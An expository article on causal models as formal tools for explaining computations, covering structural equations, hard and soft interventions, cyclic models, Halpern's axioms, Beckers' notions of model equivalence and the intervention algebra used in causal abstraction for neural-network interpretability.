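# Causal models as formal tools for explaining computations: structural equations, interventions and the intervention algebra

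## How a computation is written as a causal model

A causal model describes a system using variables and equations, where each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. Economists, epidemiologists and philosophers use such models to work out what would happen if someone changed part of the system. A computer program or an artificial neural network also has a causal model, because its parts determine one another's values. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find out which algorithms neural networks have learned, use causal models to define exactly what it means for a simple algorithm to explain a complicated network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory with definitions general enough to cover both the algorithm and the network.

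Two small programs show why the inside of a computation matters. Both take three numbers, X1, X2 and X3, and return their sum T.

- Program A computes S = X1 + X2 and then T = S + X3.
- Program B computes S' = X2 + X3 and then T = X1 + S'.

On the inputs 1, 2, 3, program A stores 3 in S and program B stores 5 in S', but both return 6. The sum is the same whichever pair is added first, so the programs return the same output on every input, and we cannot tell from inputs and outputs alone which one is running. If we overwrite the stored value with 10 after the first step, program A adds X3 and returns 13, while program B adds X1 and returns 11.

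Whether an intervention distinguishes program A from program B depends as much on the inputs as on what is overwritten. After the overwriting, program A returns 10 + X3 and program B returns 10 + X1, so on the inputs 1, 2, 1 both return 11 and the experimenter can't tell them apart. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab introduce the subject with almost the same example, asking whether a neural network that adds three numbers without error adds the first two before it brings in the third.

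### Variables, settings and mechanisms

To make this comparison exact, we need to define a program's parts and what it means to overwrite one. We start with a signature Σ = (V, Val), where V is a set of variables and Val gives each variable X in V a non-empty set Val_X of possible values. For program A, V contains X1, X2, X3, S and T, each of which ranges over the integers. The modeler has to choose which variables to include, and the signature doesn't specify how they affect one another.

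A setting picks values from the signature. A partial setting picks one value for each variable in some subset of V, such as X1 = 1, X2 = 2. A total setting picks one for every variable:

X1 = 1, X2 = 2, X3 = 3, S = 3, T = 6.

This is where program A ends up on the inputs 1, 2, 3. But the same list with S = 10 in place of S = 3 is a total setting too, although program A never reaches it when left alone. A setting is only a combination of values, with no claim that the combination can occur. (Geiger and colleagues treat a setting as a set of values and therefore assume that no two variables share a value. The 3 in X3 and the 3 in S must then count as different objects, which one can arrange by tagging each value with the name of its variable.)

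If y is a setting of the variables Y, and X is a subset of Y, then the projection Proj_X(y) is the part of y that gives the values of X. Projecting the total setting above onto S and T leaves S = 3, T = 6. Inverse projection maps a setting to all settings of a larger set of variables that contain it. For example, the inverse projection of S = 3 onto X1 and S is the set of settings with S = 3 and any integer in X1. "The output of the program" and "the value this neuron had on another input" are both projections of a total setting, and the later definitions use projection constantly.

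What ties the values together is a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism of X is a function F_X that takes in a total setting v and returns a value for X. A causal model M is a signature plus one mechanism for every variable. For program A, with lower-case letters for the values in v, the mechanisms are:

```
F_X1(v) = 0     F_X2(v) = 0     F_X3(v) = 0
F_S(v)  = x1 + x2
F_T(v)  = s + x3
```

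The zeros are placeholders. An input depends on no other variable in the model, so its mechanism has to be a constant. Running the program on 1, 2, 3 means replacing the three zeros with those numbers. Giving a program an input is therefore an intervention of the same kind as overwriting S with 10.

Strictly, F_S takes in all five values, including that of S itself, and ignores three of them. *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020) follows the convention of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in which the equation for X takes in every variable except X. The difference rarely shows in examples. Under Geiger and colleagues' convention, all mechanisms in a model have the same domain, which is convenient for operations that swap or edit them.

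### The arrows follow from the mechanisms

Textbooks often present a causal model through its graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In this formalism the graph needs no separate specification. Y is a parent of X (in symbols, Y ≺ X) when there is a setting z of all the variables other than Y, and there are two values y and y' of Y, such that

F_X(z, y) ≠ F_X(z, y').

In words: hold everything else still, in at least one arrangement, move Y alone, and the mechanism of X returns something different.

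In program A, X1 is a parent of S because changing X1 from 0 to 1 with X2 held at 0 changes the sum x1 + x2 from 0 to 1. X2 is a parent of S by the same reasoning. X3 is not, because changing it never affects x1 + x2. The parents of T are S and X3. X1 affects T only through S, so it has no effect on T when S is held fixed, which makes it an ancestor of T but not a parent. In program B, X1 and S' are both parents of T. The two programs therefore have different graphs, each determined by applying this test to the program's variables.

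A variable that appears in an equation gets an arrow only if changing it can change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill whose gas level is (gas connected × knob position) + (0 × meat cooked). Whether the meat is cooked never affects the gas level, so it gets no arrow. A graph also contains less information than the equations. For example, changing S = X1 + X2 to S = X1 × X2 leaves all the arrows the same.

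A variable's parents also depend on which variables the model includes. If we remove S from program A, so that T = X1 + X2 + X3, X1 becomes a parent of T. Removing S' from program B gives the same model. The programs differ only in a variable that a coarser signature leaves out, which is why much of the later argument is about which variables to use.

A variable's ancestors are the variables from which it can be reached by following one or more arrows from parent to child. A model is acyclic when no variable is its own ancestor. (Requiring only that no variable be its own parent would still allow cycles, such as X depending on Y and Y on X.) In a finite acyclic model, the variables can be ordered so that each comes after its parents, and running the computation means computing their values in that order. Variables without parents are inputs, variables without children are outputs, and the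 rest are intermediate. Both adding programs are acyclic.

The equations of a cyclic model may have several solutions or none. The theory still has to allow cyclic models, because simplifying an acyclic model may create cycles. For example, Geiger and colleagues simplify a model of bubble sort, a procedure that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items, into a cyclic model that has any sorted list as a solution.

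Loops in a program raise a related difficulty. The instruction X := X + 1 works in code, but no number satisfies the equation X = X + 1. One solution is to use a separate copy of X for each step, so that X₁ = X₀ + 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe this as unravelling a cyclic system into one that is acyclic through time.

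### What makes an equation structural

In algebra, Y = X + 1 and X = Y − 1 are the same equation, since any pair of numbers that satisfies one satisfies the other. As mechanisms they are different. Put Y = X + 1 into a model where X has the constant mechanism 4, and put X = Y − 1 into a model where Y has the constant mechanism 5. Left alone, the models agree. Under interventions they come apart:

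| Intervention | Model with Y = X + 1 | Model with X = Y − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | X = 4, Y = 5 | X = 4, Y = 5 |
| Set X to 10 | X = 10, Y = 11 | X = 10, Y = 5 |
| Set Y to 10 | X = 4, Y = 10 | X = 9, Y = 10 |

An equation is structural if its right-hand side determines its left-hand side and replacing that right-hand side leaves all the other equations unchanged. On the gas grill, the flame equals the gas level times the state of the igniter. A cook who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match replaces this equation by setting the flame another way. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, and the gas level stays where the knob set it.

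The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long argued that the equals sign is a poor way to write a structural equation. *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling* (Pearl, 2011) recommends either the programmer's assignment symbol := or a diagram with arrows beside the equation. Its example is a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y, with y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Read as a mechanism, the equation means that one more unit of disease severity causes β more units of symptom severity. Rearranging it to put x on the left and still reading it as a mechanism would imply that a drug that suppresses the symptom also cures the disease.

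Equations with this causal reading are about a century old. In the 1920s the American biologist Sewall Wright developed path analysis, which combines arrows with numerical coefficients, while trying to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coats of guinea pigs. In the 1940s the economist Trygve Haavelmo read economic equations as claims about the outcomes of hypothetical experiments. Pearl acknowledges that tradition as a source of his work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold modelled price fixing by wiping out equations from their model, the same operation that turns program A's 6 into a 13. Hubert Blalock and Otis Dudley Duncan brought the method into sociology, also in the 1960s.

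The causal reading later faded. Pearl blames the equals sign and readily available computing, which let researchers fit large systems of equations without keeping track of what they meant. By 1987 the statistician Bengt Muthén was suggesting that researchers give up terms such as "cause" and "effect", and a 2005 textbook described "causal modeling" as a somewhat dated expression. Pearl's history also argues for his own side of this dispute. His version of causal models made interventions central again and let a mechanism be any function, whereas earlier work had mostly used linear ones. Many current definitions descend from Halpern's notation, which has an explicit signature.

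In the 2017 paper *From Programs to Causal Models*, the philosopher Thomas Icard treats programs as causal models. He uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, and lets the tape hold the values of infinitely many variables. An intervention edits the machine's code so that it first writes the chosen values onto the tape, then checks before every instruction whether the current cell belongs to one of the variables being held fixed. If it does, the instruction runs as before but leaves the cell unchanged. One variable is a direct cause of another if two interventions that fix every variable except the effect, and differ only in the value they give the cause, result in different values of the effect.

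This is the parent test applied to a run of the program instead of a single mechanism. The program determines the arrows, but Icard proves that direct causation between its variables is only semi-decidable. A search through all pairs of interventions will eventually find any arrow that exists, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that an arrow is missing. An algorithm that could do so would also decide whether an arbitrary program computes a constant function, which is impossible.

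One approach solves a system of equations, and the other runs a program. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) bases its account of "if" sentences on running programs. For representing computations, though, the difference between the approaches is smaller than it sounds. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) proves that computable structural equation models are essentially declarative versions of a class of programs. In the other direction, *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) shows that a causal model over time, with a countably infinite set of variables, can simulate any deterministic Turing machine.

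Geiger, Harding and Icard count circuits, automata, Python programs and neural networks as causal models, as long as someone can name the variables and explain what it is to intervene on them. A mathematical function alone does not qualify. The function that maps three numbers to their sum is the same for programs A and B, and it has no intermediate value to overwrite.

### A neural network, neuron by neuron

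A neural network goes into this form with almost no work. A neuron multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(a) = max(0, a). To write the network as a causal model, make each neuron a variable and make this calculation its mechanism. Geiger and colleagues give a small example with two positive inputs, one layer of three hidden neurons and an output:

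```
Y1 = ReLU(X1 − X2)
Y2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
Y3 = ReLU(X1 + X2)
Z  = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3) / 2
```

On the inputs 5 and 3, the hidden neurons Y1, Y2 and Y3 take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. On 3 and 7, they take the values 0, 4 and 10, and the output is 7. The network returns the larger of its two inputs. Y1 + Y2 is always the gap between the inputs and Y3 is their sum, so adding the two and halving the result gives the larger number.

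The parent test gives this model nine arrows, from each input to each hidden neuron and from each hidden neuron to the output. Many other choices of weights give the same nine arrows but a different computation. In a densely connected network, the graph therefore shows little about what is computed, and nearly everything of interest is in the mechanisms. A model could also treat a whole layer as a single variable whose values are lists of numbers, instead of using one variable per neuron. Geiger and colleagues point out that the concepts a person would recognise are often spread over many neurons, and that the same neurons serve several concepts, so the neuron-by-neuron model may be both the easiest to write down and the hardest to interpret.

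Models of this kind are deterministic, so the inputs fix every other value. The usual statistical version divides the variables into endogenous ones, which the equations determine, and exogenous ones, which represent influences from outside the model, like Pearl's u. Noise is represented by a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, and the equations, which are still deterministic, turn it into a distribution over the endogenous variables.

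A causal model of a network needs little of that machinery because it leaves so little out. The grill equations, by contrast, omit the condition that there is enough oxygen to keep a flame going. A network's developers have every weight, can record every value on every input, and can overwrite any of them exactly, which no one can do with an economy or the weather. In that sense, as Geiger and colleagues observe, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network.

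It took a line of algebra to see that four equations return the larger of two numbers, and nobody can do the algebra for millions of weights. The Stanford AI Lab researchers see something of a paradox in being able to walk through every operation of a network and still not be able to say whether it is robust to certain inputs, treats all groups fairly, or is safe to deploy.

Geiger, Harding and Icard begin by imagining a science of the mind in which researchers can record and alter any neural activity in a brain with unlimited precision. Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor, David Marr and others argued from the 1970s onward that scientists in that position would still be far from understanding thought. Cognitive science developed largely from the conviction that good explanations of thinking are at a higher level and describe computations over internal representations. Nobody has such access to a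 brain, but researchers ordinarily have it to artificial networks, limited only by available computing power.

So people still need a description in fewer and more familiar variables, and some assurance that it is true of the network. Such descriptions are easy to write. For example, "compare the two inputs, then copy the larger one" is a readable algorithm that matches the small network above on every input. But we can't tell from matching outputs whether the network gets its answer this way, just as we can't tell whether program A or program B is running.

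## Solutions and hard interventions

An experimenter tells program A from program B by overwriting a stored value and seeing what the program returns. Formalizing this requires defining exactly which combinations of values a model's equations allow, and how overwriting one value changes those combinations.

A solution of a causal model M is a total setting that satisfies all of its equations at once. The solution set collects them:

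Solve(M) = { v : Proj_X(v) = F_X(v) for every variable X in V }

A total setting is a solution if every variable has the value that its mechanism returns. The total setting that program A reaches on the inputs 1, 2, 3, with S = 3 and T = 6, is a solution. If we change only S, to 10, the setting is no longer a solution, because the mechanism of S still returns 3 and the mechanism of T now returns 13 instead of 6.

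In an acyclic model with finitely many variables, computing the values in causal order always finds the only solution, even though the definition doesn't mention time or the order of steps. We can list the variables so that each comes after its parents. The first variable has no parents, so changing one variable at a time never affects what its mechanism returns. With finitely many variables, a series of such changes leads from any total setting to any other, so the mechanism is constant and every solution must contain the value it returns. The mechanism of the next variable can depend only on the first, whose value we now know, so it also returns a single value that every solution must contain. Repeating this reasoning to the end of the list leaves one candidate, which satisfies every equation because each value came from its own equation. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many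 Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2022) proves uniqueness by the same kind of induction.

The argument starts from a first variable, and an infinite model may not have one. Suppose X1 copies X2, X2 copies X3, and so on forever. No variable is its own ancestor, but any row that repeats one number throughout is a solution.

### Overwriting a value

A hard intervention i is a partial setting of finitely many variables. Applying it to M gives a new model M_i, in which each variable set by i has a constant mechanism that returns its assigned value. The other mechanisms stay the same. The overwriting that made program A return 13 is the hard intervention X1 = 1, X2 = 2, X3 = 3, S = 10. It turns the mechanism of S into a constant, so the arrows from X1 and X2 to S disappear. Many authors call hard interventions perfect interventions and write them with Pearl's do-operator, as in do(S = 10). A soft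 intervention may replace a mechanism with any function, not only a constant.

The solution function of M sends each hard intervention to the solutions of the changed model:

M(i) = Solve(M_i)

M(∅) is the solution set without any intervention. The solution function contains everything an experimenter could learn by fixing some variables and observing the rest.

Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* that a hard intervention can remove arrows but never add one, so it can't create a cycle. A finite acyclic model therefore has exactly one solution under every hard intervention. For example, a neural network without feedback still has exactly one output for any given input after a researcher overwrites any of its neurons.

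### Two loops

Cyclic models have no such guarantee. Geiger and colleagues give two small systems in which X is a whole number from 0 to 9 and Y is true or false. In both, X is 6 if Y is true and 0 if Y is false.

In the contradictory loop, Y is true when X is at most 5. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false. If Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true. Both values of Y lead to a contradiction, so the system has no solution.

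In the consistent loop, Y is true when X exceeds 5. If Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y true. If Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y false. The system therefore has two solutions, (6, true) and (0, false).

Fixing either variable cuts the loop and leaves an acyclic model with one solution:

| Intervention | Contradictory loop | Consistent loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | no solution | (6, true) and (0, false) |
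| X = 3 | (3, true) | (3, false) |
| X = 8 | (8, false) | (8, true) |
| Y = true | (6, true) | (6, true) |
| Y = false | (0, false) | (0, false) |

An intervention can thus create a solution where there was none. It can also destroy one, if it leaves part of a loop in place. Bongers and colleagues show this with a system of three real-valued variables. Without its noise terms, it is:

```
x1 = x2        x2 = x1 + x3        x3 = −x1
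```

Putting the equation for x3 into the equation for x2 gives x2 = 0, so the only solution has all three variables at 0. If we fix x3 at 1, the remaining equations are x1 = x2 and x2 = x1 + 1, which have no solution. If we also fix x2 at 1, the model has a solution again, with all three variables at 1. If we instead fix only x3, at 0, the remaining equations are x1 = x2 and x2 = x1, which hold whenever x1 and x2 are equal.

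If a definition required every model to have a solution, some interventions would be undefined, because they produce models without one. Bongers and colleagues avoid this by defining a model separately from its solutions, so that intervening always produces another model. Geiger and colleagues likewise let the solution set be empty.

### What a loop can represent

We can read a cyclic model as a rule for updating values over time, where the solutions are the states that the rule leaves unchanged. If we update X and Y simultaneously in the contradictory loop, starting from (0, false), the states are (0, true), (6, true), (6, false) and then (0, false) again. The system repeats this cycle forever, which is consistent with the loop having no solution.

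A weakness of this reading is that the outcome can depend on the order of updating, which the equations don't specify. In the consistent loop, if we start from (0, true) and update both variables together, the values alternate between (6, false) and (0, true) and never reach either solution. If we instead update X first and then Y, they settle at (6, true) after one round.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, start from the dynamics and derive the equations. Their main example is a row of masses joined by springs between two walls, with friction. Wherever the masses start, they come to rest at the same positions. For two masses with identical springs and walls at 0 and 3, the resting positions satisfy

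```
q1 = q2 / 2        q2 = (q1 + 3) / 2
```

The solution is q1 = 1, q2 = 2. If someone holds the second mass at 2.4, the first comes to rest at 1.2, as its equation predicts. The model is cyclic because each mass affects the other. This is not paradoxical, since the variables are resting positions, not positions at particular moments.

The derivation also shows that calling an equation "structural" adds information about which variable it belongs to. At rest, every rate of change is zero, so the physical equations have the form 0 = (some expression), which doesn't indicate the variable. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with its variable. Without the labels, nobody could tell which equation to replace when holding a mass still.

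This reading works only if the system settles, both when left alone and after each intervention of interest. In the standard predator-prey model, the two populations rise and fall around a balance point without converging to it. Solving the equations still gives that point, but predicting that the populations will end up there would be a mistake. The resting-point model also omits how fast a system settles, and quite different dynamics can lead to the same equations.

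### Three properties of every solution function

Not every assignment of outcomes to interventions could come from a set of equations. In the 1990s David Galles and Judea Pearl identified properties that solution functions must have, and Halpern built on their work. Three of these properties relate the outcomes of different interventions. Below, "i, W = w" means the intervention i together with W = w, where i doesn't already fix W.

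Effectiveness means that an intervention succeeds. A variable that someone sets to a value has that value in every solution:

if v ∈ M(i), then Proj_I(v) = i, where I is the set of variables that i fixes.

Composition means that fixing a variable at a value it already has in some solution leaves that solution in place:

if v ∈ M(i) and v contains W = w, then v ∈ M(i, W = w).

Reversibility goes from larger interventions to a smaller one. If the same total setting results from fixing W and also from fixing Y, then it is a solution when neither is fixed:

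if v ∈ M(i, W = w) and v ∈ M(i, Y = y), then v ∈ M(i), for different variables W and Y.

The consistent loop illustrates all three. Fixing X at 3 gives (3, false), which contains X = 3, as effectiveness requires. Since (3, false) already contains Y = false, also fixing Y at false doesn't change the solution, as composition requires. Fixing Y at true gives (6, true), and so does fixing X at 6. (6, true) is also a solution without any intervention, as reversibility requires.

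In the contradictory loop, fixing Y at true gives (6, true), but fixing X at 6 gives (6, false). No total setting is a solution both when only X is fixed and when only Y is fixed, so reversibility doesn't imply that the system has a solution without an intervention.

Effectiveness holds because the new mechanism is a constant. Composition holds because v satisfies every equation in M_i and also satisfies the one new equation, W = w. Reversibility holds because a solution with W fixed can violate only the equation for W in M_i, and a solution with Y fixed can violate only the equation for Y. A total setting that is both must therefore satisfy every equation in M_i.

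### Which axioms are enough

Halpern asked in 2000 whether properties like these capture everything that structural equations imply about interventions. He used a formal language that combines basic statements of the form "after setting Y to y, φ holds" using "and", "or" and "not". A list of axioms is sound for a class of models if every statement derivable from the list is true in all of them, and complete if every statement true in all of them is derivable from the list.

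Halpern and Peters restate his results for models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, where every hard intervention is allowed. Each list below also includes ordinary logic and the requirement that every variable take exactly one value from its range.

| Class of models | Axioms that suffice |
|---|---|
| All models, cyclic or not | Effectiveness, composition, reversibility, and exactly one outcome whenever an intervention fixes all variables but one |
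| Models with one solution under every intervention | The same list, with exactly one outcome under every intervention |
| Acyclic models | Effectiveness, composition, exactly one outcome under every intervention, and no circle of variables in which each affects the next |

Halpern proved the results for the general and acyclic cases. The list of axioms for models with unique solutions is the general list plus the axiom that Halpern and Peters match with unique solutions.

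Reversibility is missing from the acyclic list because it follows from the other axioms. Suppose that fixing W and fixing Y both lead to v, and that Y comes before W in causal order. Fixing W can't affect Y, so Y has the same value in v as it does when neither variable is fixed. By composition, fixing Y at that value changes nothing. Since fixing Y leads to v, v is also the outcome when neither variable is fixed.

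For these finite models, the general list is strong enough to recover the equations from the solution function, which gives the outcomes of every hard intervention. We find the mechanism of X by fixing every other variable and recording the value of X, for each combination of values. Composition ensures that every outcome of every intervention satisfies the equations found this way. Reversibility ensures the converse, that whatever satisfies the equations is an outcome, which we can show by releasing the fixed variables one at a time.

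This depends on Halpern's convention, which keeps X out of its own mechanism. Geiger and colleagues allow a variable to appear in its own mechanism, and hard interventions can then fail to distinguish two different mechanisms. For example, the equations x = 4 − x and x = 2 both have the solution 2, and any hard intervention on x replaces the whole equation. Doubling the mechanism's output does distinguish them, because the first equation becomes x = 8 − 2x, whose solution is 8/3, and the second becomes x = 4.

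### Keeping only the responses

If the responses determine the equations, one could start from the responses and drop the equations. Halpern and Peters do this in the generalized structural-equations models they proposed in 2021. Such a model has a signature, a set of allowed interventions, and a function that maps each allowed intervention, together with the values of any exogenous variables, to a set of outcomes. The outcomes don't have to come from solving equations and only have to satisfy effectiveness.

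The main reason for the change is to handle continuous time. A model of a room's temperature may need a separate variable for every instant, which means infinitely many variables with infinitely many values each, and the standard definition of Pearl and Halpern allows neither. An equation can't compute each temperature from the one at the previous instant, because there is always another instant between any two. The effect of holding the temperature at 20 degrees for an hour is still clear, and a generalized model can record it directly. Halpern and Peters have built such models for differential equations, for systems that mix continuous change with discrete jumps, and for rule-based models from molecular biology.

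Generalized models can also describe finite situations that no equations over the same variables fit. In one example, a dollar lies under shell 1 of two shells. Suzy turns over one shell, and the house then turns over the other. She wins the dollar if she turns over shell 1 and nothing if she turns over shell 2. Both shells end up turned over either way, so an equation for her winnings would have to return 1 in one case and 0 in the other from the same input values.

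The example satisfies all of Halpern's general axioms only because it allows just two interventions, turning over shell 1 and turning over shell 2, so the axioms about fixing nearly all the variables never apply. Halpern and Peters conclude that the general axioms are no longer complete for structural equations when some interventions are not allowed. Adding a variable for the shell Suzy chose would restore the equations, so the example may show only that the modeler left out a relevant variable. But modelers often do this, and a generalized model is still accurate when they do.

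Dropping the equations also separates properties that structural equations tied together. Halpern and Peters show that composition, acyclicity, having at least one outcome and having at most one outcome can each hold or fail independently, and that each has its own axiom. Acyclicity needs a stricter definition, because one variable can affect two others jointly without affecting either alone. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and fixing any one of them allows exactly the outcomes with an even number of ones. Fixing C doesn't change which values A or B can take individually, but it determines whether they must be equal or different. Halpern and Peters therefore classify this model as cyclic, although it would be acyclic if we tested only the effects on one variable at a time.

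With infinitely many variables, reversibility has no counterpart in the formal language, because it mentions every variable at once and formulas are finite. Formulas may also fail to identify a model. For example, two models can have infinitely many variables that are each 0 or 1, with doing nothing as the only allowed intervention. The outcomes of one are all settings with finitely many zeros, and the outcomes of the other are all settings with finitely many ones. The two models have no outcome in common, but exactly the same formulas are true of both, because any formula mentions only finitely many variables and every combination of values for those variables occurs in both models.

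A complete list of a model's responses to interventions leaves out the mechanisms, which is the larger loss when the goal is to explain a computation. The list shows what happens under each intervention but not how one variable's value comes from the others. It can also be enormous. With ten variables, an intervention can leave each one alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions to list. Ten equations may contain the same information. A readable algorithm is useful mainly because it is much shorter than the list of everything it implies.

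### Comparing models with different variables

Under Halpern's convention, two finite models with the same variables have the same solution function only if they have the same equations, so they are simple to compare. But explanations usually leave variables out. For example, one model might contain only E = C, while another contains D = C and E = D. Both seem to relate C and E in the same way, but the larger model adds D as a step between them.

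Halpern's test for such cases is conservative equivalence. Two models pass if every intervention on their shared variables gives those variables the same values in both models, with any extra exogenous variables in the larger model held at one chosen setting. Programs A and B pass when the shared variables are X1, X2, X3 and T. Because the test compares only the values of the shared variables, two different algorithms can pass it.

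Beckers argues that it is too weak even for the shared variables. In one of his examples, all variables are true or false, and the larger model includes

```
B = A and not C        E = B or C or F
```

Removing B gives the logically equivalent equation E = A or C or F, so no intervention on the remaining variables distinguishes the two models. But in the smaller model, A being true is enough by itself to make E true. In the larger one, A acts only through B, and C can block it. When A and C are both true, they contribute equally to E in the smaller model, but only C contributes in the larger one.

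To capture the difference, Beckers calls one set of values directly sufficient for another if the first guarantees the second whatever the remaining variables are set to. The first set is sufficient for the second if a chain of directly sufficient steps leads from one to the other. In the model with D = C and E = D, C being true is sufficient for E being true, by way of D. In the model with B, A being true isn't sufficient for E being true, because the first step isn't directly sufficient. Two models are functionally equivalent if they agree on all sufficiency relations among their shared variables, and Beckers proves that functionally equivalent models are conservatively equivalent.

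Functionally equivalent models can still differ in their arrows. Suppose one model has X = D and Y = D, and another has X = D, V = D and Y = (V and X) or D. They agree on what is sufficient for what, but X can affect Y only in the larger model, if someone sets V to true and D to false. Beckers therefore also requires models to agree about ancestors, including which changes in their values lead to which changes in their descendants. Models that meet both requirements are causally equivalent. They may still differ in the number of steps or separate paths between two variables, since a modeler can nearly always find another variable to insert between a cause and its effect.

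Beckers acknowledges that the case for the stricter definition rests on intuitions about examples. Someone who cares only about predicting the shared variables could reply that conservative equivalence is enough, since the disagreement over A appears only when someone intervenes on B. This reply is weaker if the smaller model is meant to explain the larger one, because a reader of the smaller model would wrongly conclude that nothing can block the effect of A.

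These definitions all assume that the two models share some variables, with the same possible values. That suits a modeler who adds or removes a variable. But a network's neurons hold long lists of real numbers, while an algorithm's variables might be "the larger input" or "the sum so far". Comparing them requires a map from the values of one model to the values of the other, and Beckers leaves extending the definitions to such maps for later work.

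## Editing mechanisms, and the intervention algebra

To compare a network with an algorithm, we must decide which operation on the neurons corresponds to setting one of the algorithm's variables. Hard interventions are often too crude, because the algorithm's variable may not match any neuron or group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore start from a much larger class of operations, which includes every possible edit to a model's mechanisms. They then pick out the sets of edits that combine the same way hard interventions do.

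### Three ways to change a rule

Suppose a model has two variables. X is a whole number from 0 to 9 and has the constant mechanism 0. Y is true when X exceeds 5 and false otherwise. We can change the mechanism of Y in three ways:

- A hard intervention sets Y to true.
- A soft intervention gives Y a new rule, such as "true when X is at most 5".
- An interventional computes the new rule from the old one. For example, it can negate whatever rule Y has.

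On this model, the soft intervention and the interventional have the same result, because negating "X exceeds 5" gives "X is at most 5". They differ if Y starts with another rule or if we apply them twice:

| Edit | Starting from x > 5 | Starting from x > 2 | Twice, starting from x > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set Y to true | always true | always true | always true |
| Replace the rule with x ≤ 5 | x ≤ 5 | x ≤ 5 | x ≤ 5 |
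| Negate the rule | x ≤ 5 | x ≤ 2 | x > 5 |

A soft intervention on a finite set of variables replaces each variable's mechanism with a function from total settings to values of that variable. An interventional on a set of variables takes all their current mechanisms as input and returns a new mechanism for each. A hard intervention is a soft intervention whose functions are constant, and a soft intervention is an interventional whose output does not depend on its input.

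The three classes differ greatly in size. There are only two hard interventions on Y. The two variables have 10 × 2 = 20 total settings, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible rules for Y, and as many soft interventions on Y alone. An interventional on Y assigns a new rule to each of the 1,048,576 old ones, and the number of ways to do that has more than six million digits.

A hard intervention can only remove arrows, but the other two kinds can add them. Geiger and colleagues define an interventional that negates the rule for Y and makes X depend on Y. Applying it once to the model above produces the contradictory loop from the previous section. Applying it again restores the original rule for Y and produces the consistent loop.

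Some authors call hard interventions structural, and some call edits that depend on the old mechanism parametric. Soft interventions have a longer history in statistics, but *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) credits Massidda and colleagues with bringing them into the theory of causal abstraction in 2023. They were needed there because they arise as soon as a modeler groups variables. In the small network that returns the larger of two inputs, suppose we treat the hidden neurons Y1 and Y2 as one variable whose value is a pair. Overwriting Y1 with 0 fixes half of the pair and lets the other half vary with the inputs, so the pair gets a new rule, (0, ReLU(X2 − X1)), instead of a fixed value.

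### Why replacing mechanisms is not enough

Soft interventions still replace a variable's whole mechanism. This is a problem when a concept is spread across several neurons, or when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it represents several concepts. Connectionist researchers were already describing polysemantic neurons in the 1980s.

A network with two inputs, L and R, and two neurons shows the difficulty:

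```
N1 = L + R        N2 = L − R
```

Neither neuron holds L or R by itself, but together they determine both, since L is half the sum of N1 and N2 and R is half their difference. Suppose an experimenter wants to set L to 5 in these neurons without changing R. (Changing the input L would also affect any other neurons that use it.) N1 and N2 should then be 6 and 4 when R is 1, and 7 and 3 when R is 2. No single hard intervention works in both cases, because the right values depend on R.

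A soft intervention can set L to 5 by replacing the rules with N1 = 5 + R and N2 = 5 − R. If the experimenter also wants to set R to 0, the soft intervention for that, N1 = L and N2 = L, replaces both rules again and undoes the edit to L. In the other order, the edit to L undoes the edit to R. The experimenter could write a third soft intervention to set both at once, but then L and R no longer behave like two things that can be set separately.

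An interventional avoids this by reading the current value of R off the mechanisms it is about to change:

```
r = (F_N1(v) − F_N2(v)) / 2
new F_N1(v) = 5 + r        new F_N2(v) = 5 − r
```

If an earlier edit set R to 0 in these neurons, r is 0, and both neurons end up at 5. With a matching interventional for R, the two edits give the same result in either order. Geiger, Harding and Icard make a similar point about a logic circuit in which one gate's output depends on two hidden quantities. An edit that sets one quantity must account for any earlier edit to the other, or the order of the edits will matter.

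*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) also goes beyond hard interventions to define abstraction precisely for concepts distributed over several variables. Its framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose.

The drawback of allowing every interventional is that most don't isolate any part of the model. For example, an interventional might swap the rules of two neurons if a third neuron's rule is constant, and scramble all three rules otherwise. Geiger and colleagues call the full class of interventionals "unruly" and look for a condition that selects the well-behaved sets.

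### Two laws of hard interventions

Write x ∘ y for performing x first and then y. (Mathematicians usually write composition the other way round.) If x and y are hard interventions on one variable each, they obey two laws:

- If they set different variables, the order is irrelevant: x ∘ y = y ∘ x.
- If they set the same variable, the later one overwrites the earlier: x ∘ y = y.

In program A, setting S to 10 and X3 to 5 gives the same model in either order, but setting S to 10 and then to 4 is the same as only setting it to 4. Geiger and colleagues call the first law commutativity and the second left-annihilativity. Two sequences of interventions are equal if they turn any given model into the same model. The laws therefore describe how interventions combine, whereas effectiveness, composition and reversibility, which Galles and Pearl studied, describe the outcomes of interventions.

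An intervention algebra is a set of operations, with a way of combining them, that is isomorphic to the hard interventions on some signature. This means that we can pair the operations one-to-one with the hard interventions so that combining two operations always corresponds to combining the interventions paired with them.

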